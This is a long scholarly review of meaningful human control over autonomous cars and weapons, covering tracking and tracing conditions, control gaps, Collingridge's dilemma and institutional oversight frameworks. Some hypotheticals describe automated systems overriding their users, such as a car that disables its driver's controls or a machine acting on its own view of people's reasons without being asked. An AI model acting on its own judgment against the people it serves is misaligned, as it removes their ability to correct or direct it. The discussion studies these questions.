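A mechanism is responsive if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act differently and to act on them. A person can recognise a reason without acting on it. Someone with agoraphobia, for example, may see a person in the street who needs help, fully accept that they ought to go out, and stay indoors because of the phobia. The mechanism is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others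 may react to them morally because of this. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well, but the mechanism is not their own because somebody else installed it.

A person can have guidance control without being able to bring about a different outcome. In a standard example, a learner driver turned right in a car with dual controls. If the learner had tried to go left, the instructor would have forced the car right anyway. The learner still guided the car to the right, for their own reasons.

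Fischer and Ravizza wrote about what goes on inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, drawing support from philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that the mind can extend into tools. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven probably need only the weaker claim that people act by means of the system, as they do by means of a letter or a subordinate.

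### Tracking

Responsiveness concerns what would happen if things were different. To make this precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Philosophers had often defined knowledge as justified true belief, but this definition has counterexamples. In one, a viewer watches Federer closing in on victory over Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees the old match point and switches off. Play then resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief that Federer is the champion is justified, but it is true only by luck.

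Nozick's definition excludes such luck. A person S knows a proposition P if:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

The viewer fails condition 3, because they would have believed in Federer's victory even if he had lost after the rain. The condition needs its "were" and "would" because in standard logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would then pass whenever the temperature is 20, because "the temperature is not 20" is false. It fails Nozick's condition, because it would still read 20 if the temperature were different.

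Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea twice. The system has to track the relevant facts, so that it would register children near a target if they were there and would not if they weren't. It also has to track people's moral reasons. If R is a reason and A is the behaviour it calls for, the requirement is roughly this:

- If R held, the system would do A.
- If R did not hold, the system would not do A, unless some other reason called for it.

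In the feedback loop, tracking concerns the set-point *r*, which has to change when the reasons for it change.

A system can give the right answers without tracking human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking need not be perfect, and a probabilistic system can qualify, but someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose. The tracking condition also requires a system to respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", so a good record that nobody can explain or check is not sufficient.

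Engineers can improve tracking without changing the machine. If an automated car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a road authority can give such cars their own lanes, where the reasons the cars cannot respond to do not arise.

### Tracing

The tracing condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. Philosophers already used the word "tracing" for cases like drunk driving, where they trace the driver's responsibility for a crash back to the decision to drink. With an autonomous system, responsibility may have to be traced through several people.

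Van den Hoven had worked on such a case in aviation. Collision-avoidance equipment can make an airliner swerve within a split second, and pilots normally defer to it. A pilot may be unable to correct the equipment at that moment, but has a duty beforehand to check, or have someone else check, whether it would let them do what they ought to do. The pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed in their task, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

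A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

The same person must understand both the system and their own responsibility. It is not enough for one person to meet the first requirement and another to meet the second. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the same division of knowledge and responsibility in partly automated cars. The manufacturer knows where the technology fails but shifts responsibility to drivers through the terms and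 conditions, and the drivers accept it without knowing what they are accepting.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use tracing to answer the dispute about NATO's procedures. They agree with Roorda that nobody needs to make a decision right before each attack, but they doubt that following the procedures is enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its explosive power, whether the enemy could take over its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. The general may be unable to judge all this even if a rule makes them responsible for it.

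How much a person has to understand is less clear. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system usually behaves or whether one needs to know its inner logic, and illustrates the problem with a case from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, who has the final say over hiring at his company, rejects an applicant because accredited software recommends it. He has good grounds to trust the software, but it is biased against Black women. Herbert knows that hiring is his responsibility, but he cannot explain the recommendation. Kozlovski concludes that explaining a system's outputs will often be an effective way to secure tracing. Santoni de Sio considers explainable algorithms neither necessary nor sufficient, and the example is compatible with his view. The supplier could have discovered the bias by testing the software on thousands of paired applications, identical except for race and sex,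 without being able to explain any single recommendation.

### Near and distant reasons

Designers who want a car to track human reasons need a way to arrange those reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio borrow one from the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished the intention in an act, such as opening a door on purpose, from the further intention with which someone acts, such as stealing, and from a bare intention to do something later. Michael Bratman studied the plans that coordinate such intentions over time, and Joseph Raz argued that norms can guide action in a similar way. One movement can therefore have many correct explanations. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, leave the motorway to get home, and go home to be rested for work tomorrow.

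Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place these reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the behaviour, like the intention to brake. Distal reasons are more general, usually older, and affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. Michon's three levels of driving cover the proximal part of the scale, and laws and social values extend it further. Drivers typically supply the proximal reasons and governments the distal ones. Only the order of the reasons matters, so a person on Earth who steers a rover on Mars has a proximal reason to avoid a crater, even though the command takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

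The scale supports their claim that automation can increase human control. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, with its "autopilot" switched on, hit a lorry that the sensors had failed to recognise. The car would have responded to his proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. He also intended to arrive safely, but the car was not built to detect that this intention conflicted with his leaving the controls alone. A more capable car could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane once he failed to react to its warnings.

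They also propose a simple policy for a future car. The car ignores any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then follows the most proximal of the reasons that remain. In one of their stories, Lucy insists on driving herself home through fog. Her car lets her until she approaches a wreck she has not seen. It then swerves around the wreck, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. John comes to the same wreck and would rather not stop. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

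John's story shows a weakness in the policy, because a reason's distance on the scale does not measure its moral importance. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of the car and the only way round is across a solid white line. The intention to swerve is proximal and the traffic rule is distal, so the car would stay in its lane unless its designers had also included the protection of life as a still more distal reason. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the policy only as an example and note that others could give more weight to individual freedom. They also answer the worry that machines are too stupid to understand reasons by arguing that the whole sociotechnical system has to respond to reasons, and that people or clever design can provide much of this responsiveness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had presented tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat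 both as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent.

### A car on its way past a school

Suppose an automated car is taking a passenger to a job interview at half past eight in the morning. The passenger is late and has chosen a "hurry" setting. The manufacturer wants smooth rides and has limited ordinary braking to 1 metre per second squared. The speed limit is 50 km/h, but on school days the city lowers it to 30 for 300 metres around a school. The car drives at 50, starts to slow 62 metres before the school zone, passes through it at 30 and speeds up again. The lower speed inside the zone adds about 14 seconds to the trip.

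To find out whether the car tracks the reasons of all three, we can change one thing at a time.

| What changes | What the car does if it tracks the change |
|---|---|
| The interview is cancelled and the passenger turns off "hurry" | Drives at a more economical 40 on the open road, and still at 30 past the school |
| The manufacturer halves the braking limit after complaints of carsickness | Starts to slow 123 metres before a 30 zone when driving at 50 |
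| The city lifts the 30 limit for the school holidays | Stays at 50 |
| A child runs into the road | Brakes as hard as it can |

The child's presence changes what everyone has reason to want. The passenger and the manufacturer would not put punctuality or comfort above the child's life, so a car that kept braking gently would track neither their reasons nor the city's.

Now suppose that the car recognises schools by the rows of parked cars outside, because schools in its training data always had them. It slows down correctly every morning until the school moves its drop-off point, and then it passes at 50 km/h. This car never tracked the school, even on the mornings when it slowed down. Another car identifies schools reliably but relies on a stored calendar, so it doesn't slow down when the city extends the limit to a summer course. It still tracks the facts about the building but no longer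 tracks the city's reasons. In a third car, "hurry" adds 10 km/h everywhere, including the school zone, so there the car tracks the passenger's reasons instead of the city's.

Tracing can fail while tracking succeeds. Suppose the manufacturer bought the driving software from a supplier that has since gone bankrupt. The car passes every test in the table, but nobody who still works on it understands how it does so or where it might stop working. The car responds to the right reasons, but its behaviour cannot be traced to anyone.

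### Whose reasons are relevant

The examples depend on the assumption that the city's limit matters more than the passenger's lateness, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires only that the relevant reasons be human ones. They acknowledge that people who accept the definition but disagree about norms may also disagree about whether a particular system tracks the relevant reasons. They suggest that cars should track all the traffic rules that public authorities set and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, which seems sensible but does not follow from their theory.

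Herman Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for meaningful human control* (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the reasons people act on, from normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action, and argues that systems should track the normative ones. A car would then refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed to help its owner take revenge. Kozlovski objects with the case of a gambling addict who tells the car to drive to a casino, where he means to spend his child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp's defenders could reply that an adult's freedom to make bad decisions is itself a normative reason. That may well be right, but designers would then have to weigh the father's freedom against the loss of the child's college fund, and the distinction between motivating and normative reasons does not help them do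 this.

Veluwenkamp also argues that supporters who want tracking to help assign responsibility have to accept agent-relative reasons, such as a parent's special reason to help their own child. Some moral theories, including many forms of consequentialism, hold that all reasons are agent-neutral, so if suffering is bad, everyone has the same reason to reduce it. If all reasons were agent-neutral, a car that tracked one person's reasons would track everyone's, and tracking could not be used to determine who was in control. Because it needs agent-relative reasons, the supporters' theory is less neutral between moral outlooks than it first appears.

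Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons sometimes do not settle what to do, even if everyone agrees on whose reasons count. Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither may be better than the other, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should tip the balance, and usually it would not. A car can face a similar choice between a route past a school and a route past a hospital where noise disturbs the patients. Leaving out bad reasons does not settle this choice, and neither does the scale of proximity when both reasons are equally distal.

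Philosophers disagree about how to choose in such cases. Some attribute the difficulty to vagueness and would pick a more precise standard. Ruth Chang thinks a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it, and that people shape their lives partly in this way. If she is right, an engineer who writes a tie-breaking rule may be making a commitment on behalf of passengers without their knowledge. That may matter little for a choice of route, but it would matter more in software that advises people on careers or medical treatment. Where the reasons belong to a whole city, the choice needs some kind of public decision.

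### Control by bad people

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that bad people can have meaningful human control. Their example is a commander who uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons and to the features of the battlefield that matter to the commander, which satisfies tracking. The commander understands both the weapon and their own responsibility, which satisfies tracing. The commander is therefore in control, and is guilty. Similarly, the manager of a taxi fleet who switched off the school limits to fit in more trips could not plead that the cars were out of control.

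This result is useful, but it requires the definition to use "relevant" in two senses. When the "hurry" setting overrides the school limit, the car seems to fail to track the relevant moral reasons, meaning the reasons that ought to count. When the manager overrides the same limit on purpose, the car is supposed to be tracking the relevant reasons, because "relevant" now refers to the reasons of whoever deploys the system, in this case the manager.

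Veluwenkamp's reading would avoid this. The manager's cars would fail to track because they follow bad reasons, and the manager would still be to blame because the cars' behaviour traces back to him. But meaningful human control would then come close to meaning that a machine behaves well, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want it to be only one requirement among others. On their view, a treaty that demanded meaningful human control of weapons would still need the laws of war alongside it.

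### When no one can intervene

Tracking does not require that anyone be able to stop the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control in the moral sense can extend across distance and time. Guidance control already allowed for this, as the learner driver shows. John cannot keep his car from pulling over. On this account, that puts the car under better human control, though the control is society's rather than his.

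Responsiveness to human reasons may be reliable agreement rather than control. Imagine a machine that works out for itself what people have reason to want and does it without being asked. It would be ethically responsive, because its behaviour would change as it should whenever the morally relevant reasons changed. Yet many people would say that it was wisely controlling itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracing requires a person who understands the machine and answers for it. But the definition requires this person to have understanding, without mentioning any means of switching the machine off.

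In practice, tracking human reasons is hard to separate from allowing human intervention, because people change their minds. If a city lowers a speed limit at noon and the car cannot receive the update, the car stops tracking the city's reasons at noon. Systems need some way to take in changed reasons, and when no designer foresaw those reasons, they will often depend on a person who can stop the car or recall the fleet. Tracking does not by definition require the ability to intervene, but most systems will not keep tracking for long without it. Emergency braking is different, since any human correction would come too late.

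Machines can also shape people's reasons. A contributor to the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2018) argued that people who work inside digital systems come to think in terms that suit those systems, including about ethics and the use of force, and may be poorly equipped to control them. Tracking presupposes that people have their reasons before the system responds to them. If an app that displays the minutes saved makes passengers impatient, the car's behaviour will match their reasons perfectly, but only because the app changed those reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement addresses reasons that come from manipulation, but the tracing condition keeps only the part of that requirement that concerns understanding and does not cover where people's reasons came from.

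Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that only persons can meet Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions. Responsible agents recognise each other as moral equals, answer blame with justification or remorse, and ask for and give reasons. Machines produce outputs without committing themselves to anything. In her view, this supports the principle that it is wrong to give machines authority over life and death, however advanced they become. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept nearly all her premises, since they apply the conditions to people and machines together and hold only the people responsible. But they leave open the possibility that a future weapon could remain under meaningful human control in the right kind of operation. The disagreement is about whether a machine that carries out human reasons has authority over its target or only the people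 behind it do, and showing what machines lack does not settle this.

### Control gaps

Researchers in Delft began to describe gaps in control as well as gaps in responsibility. For Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a control gap opens when a driver stops carrying out their general intentions, such as arriving safely, and the car does not carry them out either. Calvert and several colleagues recommended in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (2020) that developers and the authorities that approve vehicles look for such gaps in advance.

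Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define "control gap" differently and give the concept a larger role. They distinguish causal control, the power to bring something about, from moral control, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap exists when an agent has causal control but lacks the moral control that it should possess or at least emulate. Most autonomous machines have this gap, and companies and states may have it too, since their decision procedures can produce results that no member supports. Because control gaps expose others to unacceptable risk, people have a duty to close them. They can do so by making the agent capable of moral control, or through meaningful human control, safety engineering or social control. A fenced-off track for automated cars, for example, might work as well as meaningful human control.

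They also deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that in some cases the harm was an accident and no one is to blame, and that in others people have overlooked someone who is indirectly to blame, like the drunk driver. Kozlovski cites Sven Nyholm, among others, on the difficulty of assigning responsibility, and notes that the theory of meaningful human control is neutral on whether such gaps are possible. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp has since proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

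An engineer can look for a control gap before anyone is hurt, which is harder to do with blame. The car that recognises schools by parked cars has a gap from its first day on the road. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's definition refers to the moral control that an agent *should* have, so it depends on the same judgement about relevant reasons that tracking does. The car with the bankrupt supplier's software responds as it should, so by their definition it has no control gap, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would deny that it is under meaningful human control, because no one understands it. This difference would matter if the car ever drove past the school at 50, because nobody could say why it had done so or be sure they had repaired it.

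## Control by society and its institutions

Even if philosophers require a machine to respond to the relevant human reasons, someone has to decide which reasons are relevant. In the political sense, a society controls a technology if its members can decide together what the technology is for, and can change it or give it up when it turns out badly. A city with excellent engineers and attentive drivers can still lack this control, for example if residents first hear of self-driving taxis when the taxis start operating on their street. Santoni de Sio and colleagues place their theory of meaningful human control between the operator's control over one machine and this political control over innovation as a whole.

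### Technology as legislation

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) examined the fear that society has lost control of technology in general, which now follows its own course. His title refers to this belief, not to machines that act without step-by-step direction. Winner found the belief in the writings of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the biologist René Dubos, among many others. Dubos thought that technology could not in theory escape human control but was doing so in practice.

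The belief that technology is out of control can serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed runaway technology for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American military economy, objected that people can be captives only of other people, and that believing they are captives of weapons makes it harder to do anything about the weapons. Winner grants that such criticism makes a great deal of sense and that his own approach is one-sided. Melman's advice to look for the people in charge is clearly right for a fleet of driverless taxis, because a company chose to run it and an official chose to license it. But Winner is also interested in results that nobody chose as a whole, even though people chose every part.

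Winner argues that technology *is* legislation, since it settles how people live much as laws do. He contrasts this with the usual view that technology needs legislation, in which experts estimate the risks and costs, interest groups bargain over who bears them, and officials write rules. He compares the way modern societies accept new technologies to the framers of the American constitution sleeping through the convention of 1787. Software that keeps a car one metre away from cyclists acts like a law in this sense, because it applies in every street the car uses and to people who never ordered a taxi. A company can change this rule overnight with an update, without the public debate that a parliament would have to hold.

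Winner proposes that the people who will live with a technology should help plan it, and that non-experts should be able to understand it. It should also remain easy to change and should not make people too dependent on it. He admits that these proposals sound utopian and that nobody really knows how to carry them out. He is also sceptical of regulation, because he thinks the decision to use a technology at all matters far more than the rules for using it. He suspects that regulators may add only "a more elegant administrative facade". The history of the car partly supports him. Regulation has left many towns where people can hardly manage without a car, but seat belts and crash tests have made driving much safer and saved thousands of lives.

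Society can control a technology without having a single will, but it needs a procedure for turning disagreement into a decision. A company's managers disagree, yet the company controls its cars because it has such a procedure. A city council has one too, so it can make decisions even though cyclists, taxi passengers and taxi drivers want different things from a driverless fleet. These disagreements are a good reason to name the institution that decided, since "society" may turn out to be a narrow majority or a single department, and the decision still affects the people who lost the vote.

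### Collingridge's dilemma

The social scientist David Collingridge asked in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people so often fail to get what they want from technology. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) quotes his observation that engineers with enough money and organisation can put people on the moon. Success is much less certain when a machine can work only through people and their society, as when it provides transport for the journeys people want to make.

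Collingridge is best known for a dilemma about controlling technology. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to tell what to change. By the time they understand the effects, changing the technology is slow and expensive because businesses, habits and roads depend on it. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

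A city with driverless taxis could face the dilemma. Suppose the taxis injure a cyclist once every 2 million kilometres on average, and officials need about ten injuries to see a pattern, such as a dangerous type of junction. Fifty taxis that each drive 300 kilometres a day would take more than three and a half years to cause ten injuries. Five thousand taxis would take about two weeks. By then, however, residents may have sold their own cars and the city may have closed bus routes, which would make it harder to restrict the taxis.

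Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. This means preferring options whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct. A city could issue permits that expire after a year, let the fleet grow in steps and keep the buses running until it knows more. However, the city would then pay for half-empty buses, and the company may invest less if it might have to leave. This approach also protects against only some mistakes, because withdrawing a permit cannot undo a fatal accident.

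Reversible decisions also help address the complaint that institutions are too slow to control fast machines. If a permit expires automatically, the fleet has to stop unless the council renews it, so delay no longer favours the company. The council can also agree in advance that a named official will halt the fleet after, say, three injuries at the same junction, so that the long debate takes place before the emergency. Slowness remains a weakness when the harm is one that nobody thought to watch for.

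Researchers have since developed Collingridge's concerns under the name responsible innovation. In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described four dimensions of it, which are easy to apply to driverless taxis:

- Anticipation means asking what might happen, for example whether cheap taxis would empty the buses.
- Reflexivity means that innovators examine their own assumptions, such as the belief that a faster journey is always a better one.
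- Inclusion means involving the public and affected groups, such as blind pedestrians, early on.
- Responsiveness means changing course in the light of what people have learned.

Responsiveness matters most for control because it alone requires anyone to change anything. A company can think about the future, question its assumptions and consult blind pedestrians, and still build exactly what it had planned.

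Consultation can also leave out the most important question. In Collingridge's example, planners asked citizens which route a new road should take, but not whether they needed the road. Santoni de Sio and Fossa want people to be able to ask which kind of driving automation they need, for whom, and sometimes whether they need any, partly because engineers and officials lack some of the relevant knowledge, which is spread across society. They also think people need enough power to counter the companies that would otherwise decide. For instance, the choice of whom to endanger in an unavoidable crash affects cyclists and old people who have no influence over a driver's settings, which is an argument for leaving that choice to a body that represents everyone.

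Powerful interests may capture a regulator. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that if luxury carmakers and technology companies lead the development of automated vehicles, they may design for wealthy, able-bodied drivers, and people who cannot drive today may gain little. Inviting everyone to meetings will not prevent this, because a company can send paid experts to every meeting and a pedestrians' group usually cannot. A regulator that gets all its data from the company is also in a weak position. Besides legal powers, a regulator therefore needs its own data, staff and budget. The risk of capture is a poor reason to do without institutions, since the same companies would then meet even less resistance.

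### Oversight before, during and after use

Ilse Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, presents a framework for finding where institutions are missing. She wrote this dissertation at Delft with the support of the Dutch army, and developed the framework with Filippo Santoni de Sio and the AI researcher Virginia Dignum. It has three layers: the machine with its input, feedback and output (technical), the people who operate it (sociotechnical), and the institutions that supervise them (governance). Verdiesen examines each layer before, during and after the use of a weapon, which gives nine places where control may be present or missing. The table lists the instruments she found in the Dutch armed forces.

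| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | UN or NATO mandate for the mission | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| Sociotechnical | Rules of engagement, area of responsibility, chain of command | Forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | Report on each use of a weapon, which goes to the public prosecutor |
| Technical | Setting for the level of control over the weapon | Guidance in flight for some missiles, none for most weapons | Assessment of the damage |

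The entries depend on each other. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which limit the weapon's settings. After an attack, the damage assessment goes into the report, which should inform the evaluation.

Verdiesen finds that two mechanisms for controlling autonomous weapons are missing during use. First, no independent institution monitors the weapon. The armed forces run the targeting process themselves, and a military court can judge violations only afterwards. Second, the operators do not control the weapon's particular actions, because they set the goal and the weapon selects the means. Both gaps weaken later checks, since the reviewing body has no independent way to confirm what happened during the attack.

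The operators' lack of control follows partly from Verdiesen's definition, taken from Dutch advisory bodies, under which nobody can stop a fully autonomous weapon's attack after launch. Such a weapon therefore always leaves a gap in the table. It is less clear whether people can compensate for this before launch. Verdiesen considers the existing instruments sufficient to limit where and for how long an operation takes place, though she thinks operators may need new training. The lack of an observer is not a matter of definition, since a government could appoint one, although its armed forces would probably object to outsiders watching a live attack.

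To fill both gaps, Verdiesen proposes the Glass Box method, which she, Dignum and Andrea Aler Tubella adapted to drones and autonomous weapons. Before a flight, people translate a value into norms and then into checkable requirements. Lawfulness, for example, becomes respect for flight rules, and then a maximum height and a minimum distance from airports. Observers compare these requirements with what the drone visibly does. They do not need access to its software, which the manufacturer may keep secret and they might not understand.

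Observers who see a drone leave its permitted area can control it only if someone can call it back. Otherwise, they are only collecting evidence for later. Because they look only at visible behaviour, they may also miss a hidden fault, such as the one in the car that recognised schools by parked cars.

Lessons from a mission often fail to reach the people who set its goals. The UN or NATO writes the mandate, but each country evaluates the mission for itself, so the findings of a Dutch evaluation may have no effect on the next mandate. Verdiesen recommends using these findings when the next mandate is written. She also says that her framework still needs a structured validation study, since she has so far improved it through feedback from academic, military and industry experts. The framework helps people notice that an institution is missing, but it does not measure how dangerous the absence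 is.

Institutions can control a weapon through a slow feedback loop, although an engineer may call this governance rather than control. Verdiesen prefers the word "oversight", partly because engineers and soldiers usually take "control" to mean the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly. She quotes the philosopher Robert Goodin on what it takes to see to it that something happens. A person must make sure that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change or replace it if it doesn't. Goodin was writing about responsibility, but his steps also describe a feedback loop. A ministry that reads reports on a weapon must also be able to act on them, for example by grounding the weapon, to have control. It then has control at least over anything that happens more slowly than it can react.

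### Control spread through a military organisation

Schraagen and Verdiesen both draw on Merel Ekelhof's work on military targeting, and Verdiesen adopts Ekelhof's division of the process into six phases. Commanders state their aims, and staff then find and study possible targets and compare the available means of attack. A commander makes the decision and assigns forces, crews plan and carry out the mission, and others assess the result.

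People make decisions in every phase of the process, so a machine's effect on human control depends on the phase in which it is used. Software that proposes targets in the second phase can influence hundreds of attacks, even if a pilot carries out each one. People may keep more control over an autonomous missile that they fire at a single warship after studying the ship for weeks.

Sharing control among many people makes it stronger only if they check each other's work. Suppose five people examine every target, and each notices four out of five mistakes. If they judge independently, about 3 mistakes in 10,000 get past all of them (0.2⁵). If four of them trust the fifth, one mistake in five gets through, even though the organisation chart is the same.

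People who share control may also blame one another, but each can still be fully responsible. If five officers each knew that the target was a school, and each could have stopped the attack, all five are fully to blame. The greater danger is that each of them knows only part of what matters, which the tracing condition is meant to prevent. An army at least has a commander who makes the decision and a staff that keeps records, while ordinary street traffic has no one in that position.

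### Who has control at a zebra crossing

*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) discusses streets that automated cars share with ordinary drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Pedestrians rely on small cues to judge whether a driver will slow down, and they may misread an automated car. Some may take advantage of cautious cars by walking out in front of them. Mecacci and colleagues take three ways of coordinating people and cars from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, and consider which values each would harm.

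| Way of coordinating | Example | Values it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cars imitate human drivers | A car speeds where most drivers speed | Safety, democracy, accountability |
| People adapt to the cars | Pedestrians wear a device that buzzes when they are at risk | Autonomy, dignity, freedom, justice, privacy |
| A person handles the difficult situations | The driver takes over at a busy crossing | Safety, innovation, productivity and leisure |

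A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a collision may have to justify this to a judge. When a manufacturer programs a whole fleet to break a rule, an unelected company has in effect changed the law. This is a small example of what Winner meant by technology as legislation.

Requiring people to adapt is especially unfair to pedestrians, who did not choose to have automated cars on their roads. They would have to give up some privacy and freedom or accept more danger. An expert group advising the European Commission recommended in 2020 that cars adapt to vulnerable road users instead. Leaving difficult situations to the driver may be unsafe if the driver is not ready to take over, and it reduces the free time that makes automation attractive.

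More control can therefore do harm. In *The Control Paradox* (2020), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci points out that people delegate tasks to machines, and power to elected politicians, to gain control over the results, and then fear that they have lost it. If he is right, a driver who insists on steering through a crowded crossing may gain control over the wheel but lose some control over the more important matter of arriving without hurting anyone. Devices that buzz would likewise give the authorities more control over traffic by taking it away from pedestrians. This is a good objection to letting as many people as possible intervene. But socially embedded control also covers goals, and people can exercise it by choosing to delegate a task, provided they can take it back.

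Mecacci and colleagues propose a fourth way, in which the whole crossing responds to different people depending on the situation. They arrange these people in four levels, which from bottom to top are pedestrians and cyclists, drivers and passengers, the car's designers, and the road authority. Their rule is easiest to apply from the top down. The designers' reasons count if they are compatible with the road authority's. The drivers' reasons count if they are compatible with all the reasons above them that count, and the same test applies to the pedestrians. The system then responds to the lowest level whose reasons still count.

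Suppose a pedestrian is crossing lawfully and the driver does not want to stop. The car stops anyway, because the driver's wish conflicts with the traffic rules and so no longer counts. If a pedestrian instead walks back and forth to hold up traffic, the pedestrian's wish no longer counts and the driver's does. The driver may honk, steer carefully around the pedestrian or let the car respond. The car still will not hit the pedestrian, because the authority's concern for safety always applies.

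Pedestrians lose under this rule whenever they disagree with a higher level that obeys the law, even though the rule seems to put them first. Suppose an old man hesitates at the kerb and wants the cars to wait, but the manufacturer wants its cars to keep moving until someone steps onto the crossing. If the law doesn't cover this, the manufacturer's wish is compatible with it, and the old man has to give way. The company therefore decides wherever legislators have left a gap. A protester who blocks the crossing to demand a lower speed limit would count as just another nuisance, and the rule gives pedestrians no way to change what the authority wants.

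Mecacci and colleagues offer the rule only as an example and say that their theory does not determine which values should come first. They also leave to further research how a machine could detect that someone's reasons no longer count. Detecting this will be difficult because a person who lingers on a crossing may be making trouble or may have dropped their keys.

### What socially embedded control would require

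None of these writers gives a complete list of what socially embedded control would require. The following list combines their proposals:

1. The public has a say over the goals, including whether to use the technology at all. Collingridge's road example supports this, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa ask for it in driving automation.
2. Information about the system in use reaches a body that is able to act on it. Verdiesen finds that an independent body of this kind is missing for autonomous weapons.
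3. Someone has the power to change or withdraw the system at an acceptable cost. This follows from Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible and from Winner's principle of flexibility.
4. Named people understand the system and answer for it to a forum. The need for understanding comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, and the need for a forum from Verdiesen, who relies on the political scientist Mark Bovens.
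5. Affected people can object and receive an answer. This goes slightly further than Winner, who wants them to take part in planning, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa, who want them to have enough power to counter dominant companies.
6. A known procedure settles conflicts between people's reasons. The four levels of Mecacci and colleagues are one attempt at this.

Suppose a company has trained its driverless taxis on local drivers' behavior, and the taxis creep forward while people are still on a crossing. Blind pedestrians hear the cars move and step back. They complain to the city, which obtains the company's driving records and finds that the complaint is correct. The engineer in charge of the software has to explain the taxis' behavior at a council hearing, where passengers object that longer stops would slow their journeys. The council votes to make longer stops a condition of the company's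 permit.

If the blind pedestrians had had no way to complain, the problem might have gone unnoticed until there was an accident. If the city had been unable to get the records, the company could have denied the problem, and without power over the permit, the council could have obtained only a promise. If the council could decide how long the taxis wait but not whether the city should have them, the city's residents would be in the same position as the citizens whom planners consulted only about the road's route.

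A junta could meet several of the requirements, but society would not control the taxis unless the public had a say in the goals and a way to object.

The requirements can also conflict. A thorough hearing takes time, and a dangerous taxi may stay on the road until the hearing ends. The city could suspend the taxis first and hear objections afterwards, which is probably wise when lives are at risk. But a person who cannot drive and no longer has a bus service may then miss a hospital appointment, so passengers also need a quick way to object.

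## Experiments and surveys on human supervisors

Socially embedded control would matter less if drivers could do the job that narrow control requires of them. At SAE level 2, for example, the driver has to watch the software and be ready to correct it at any moment. Psychologists have studied people in such jobs for decades, and most of their findings are discouraging.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, but can automate only the parts they understand well enough to program. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

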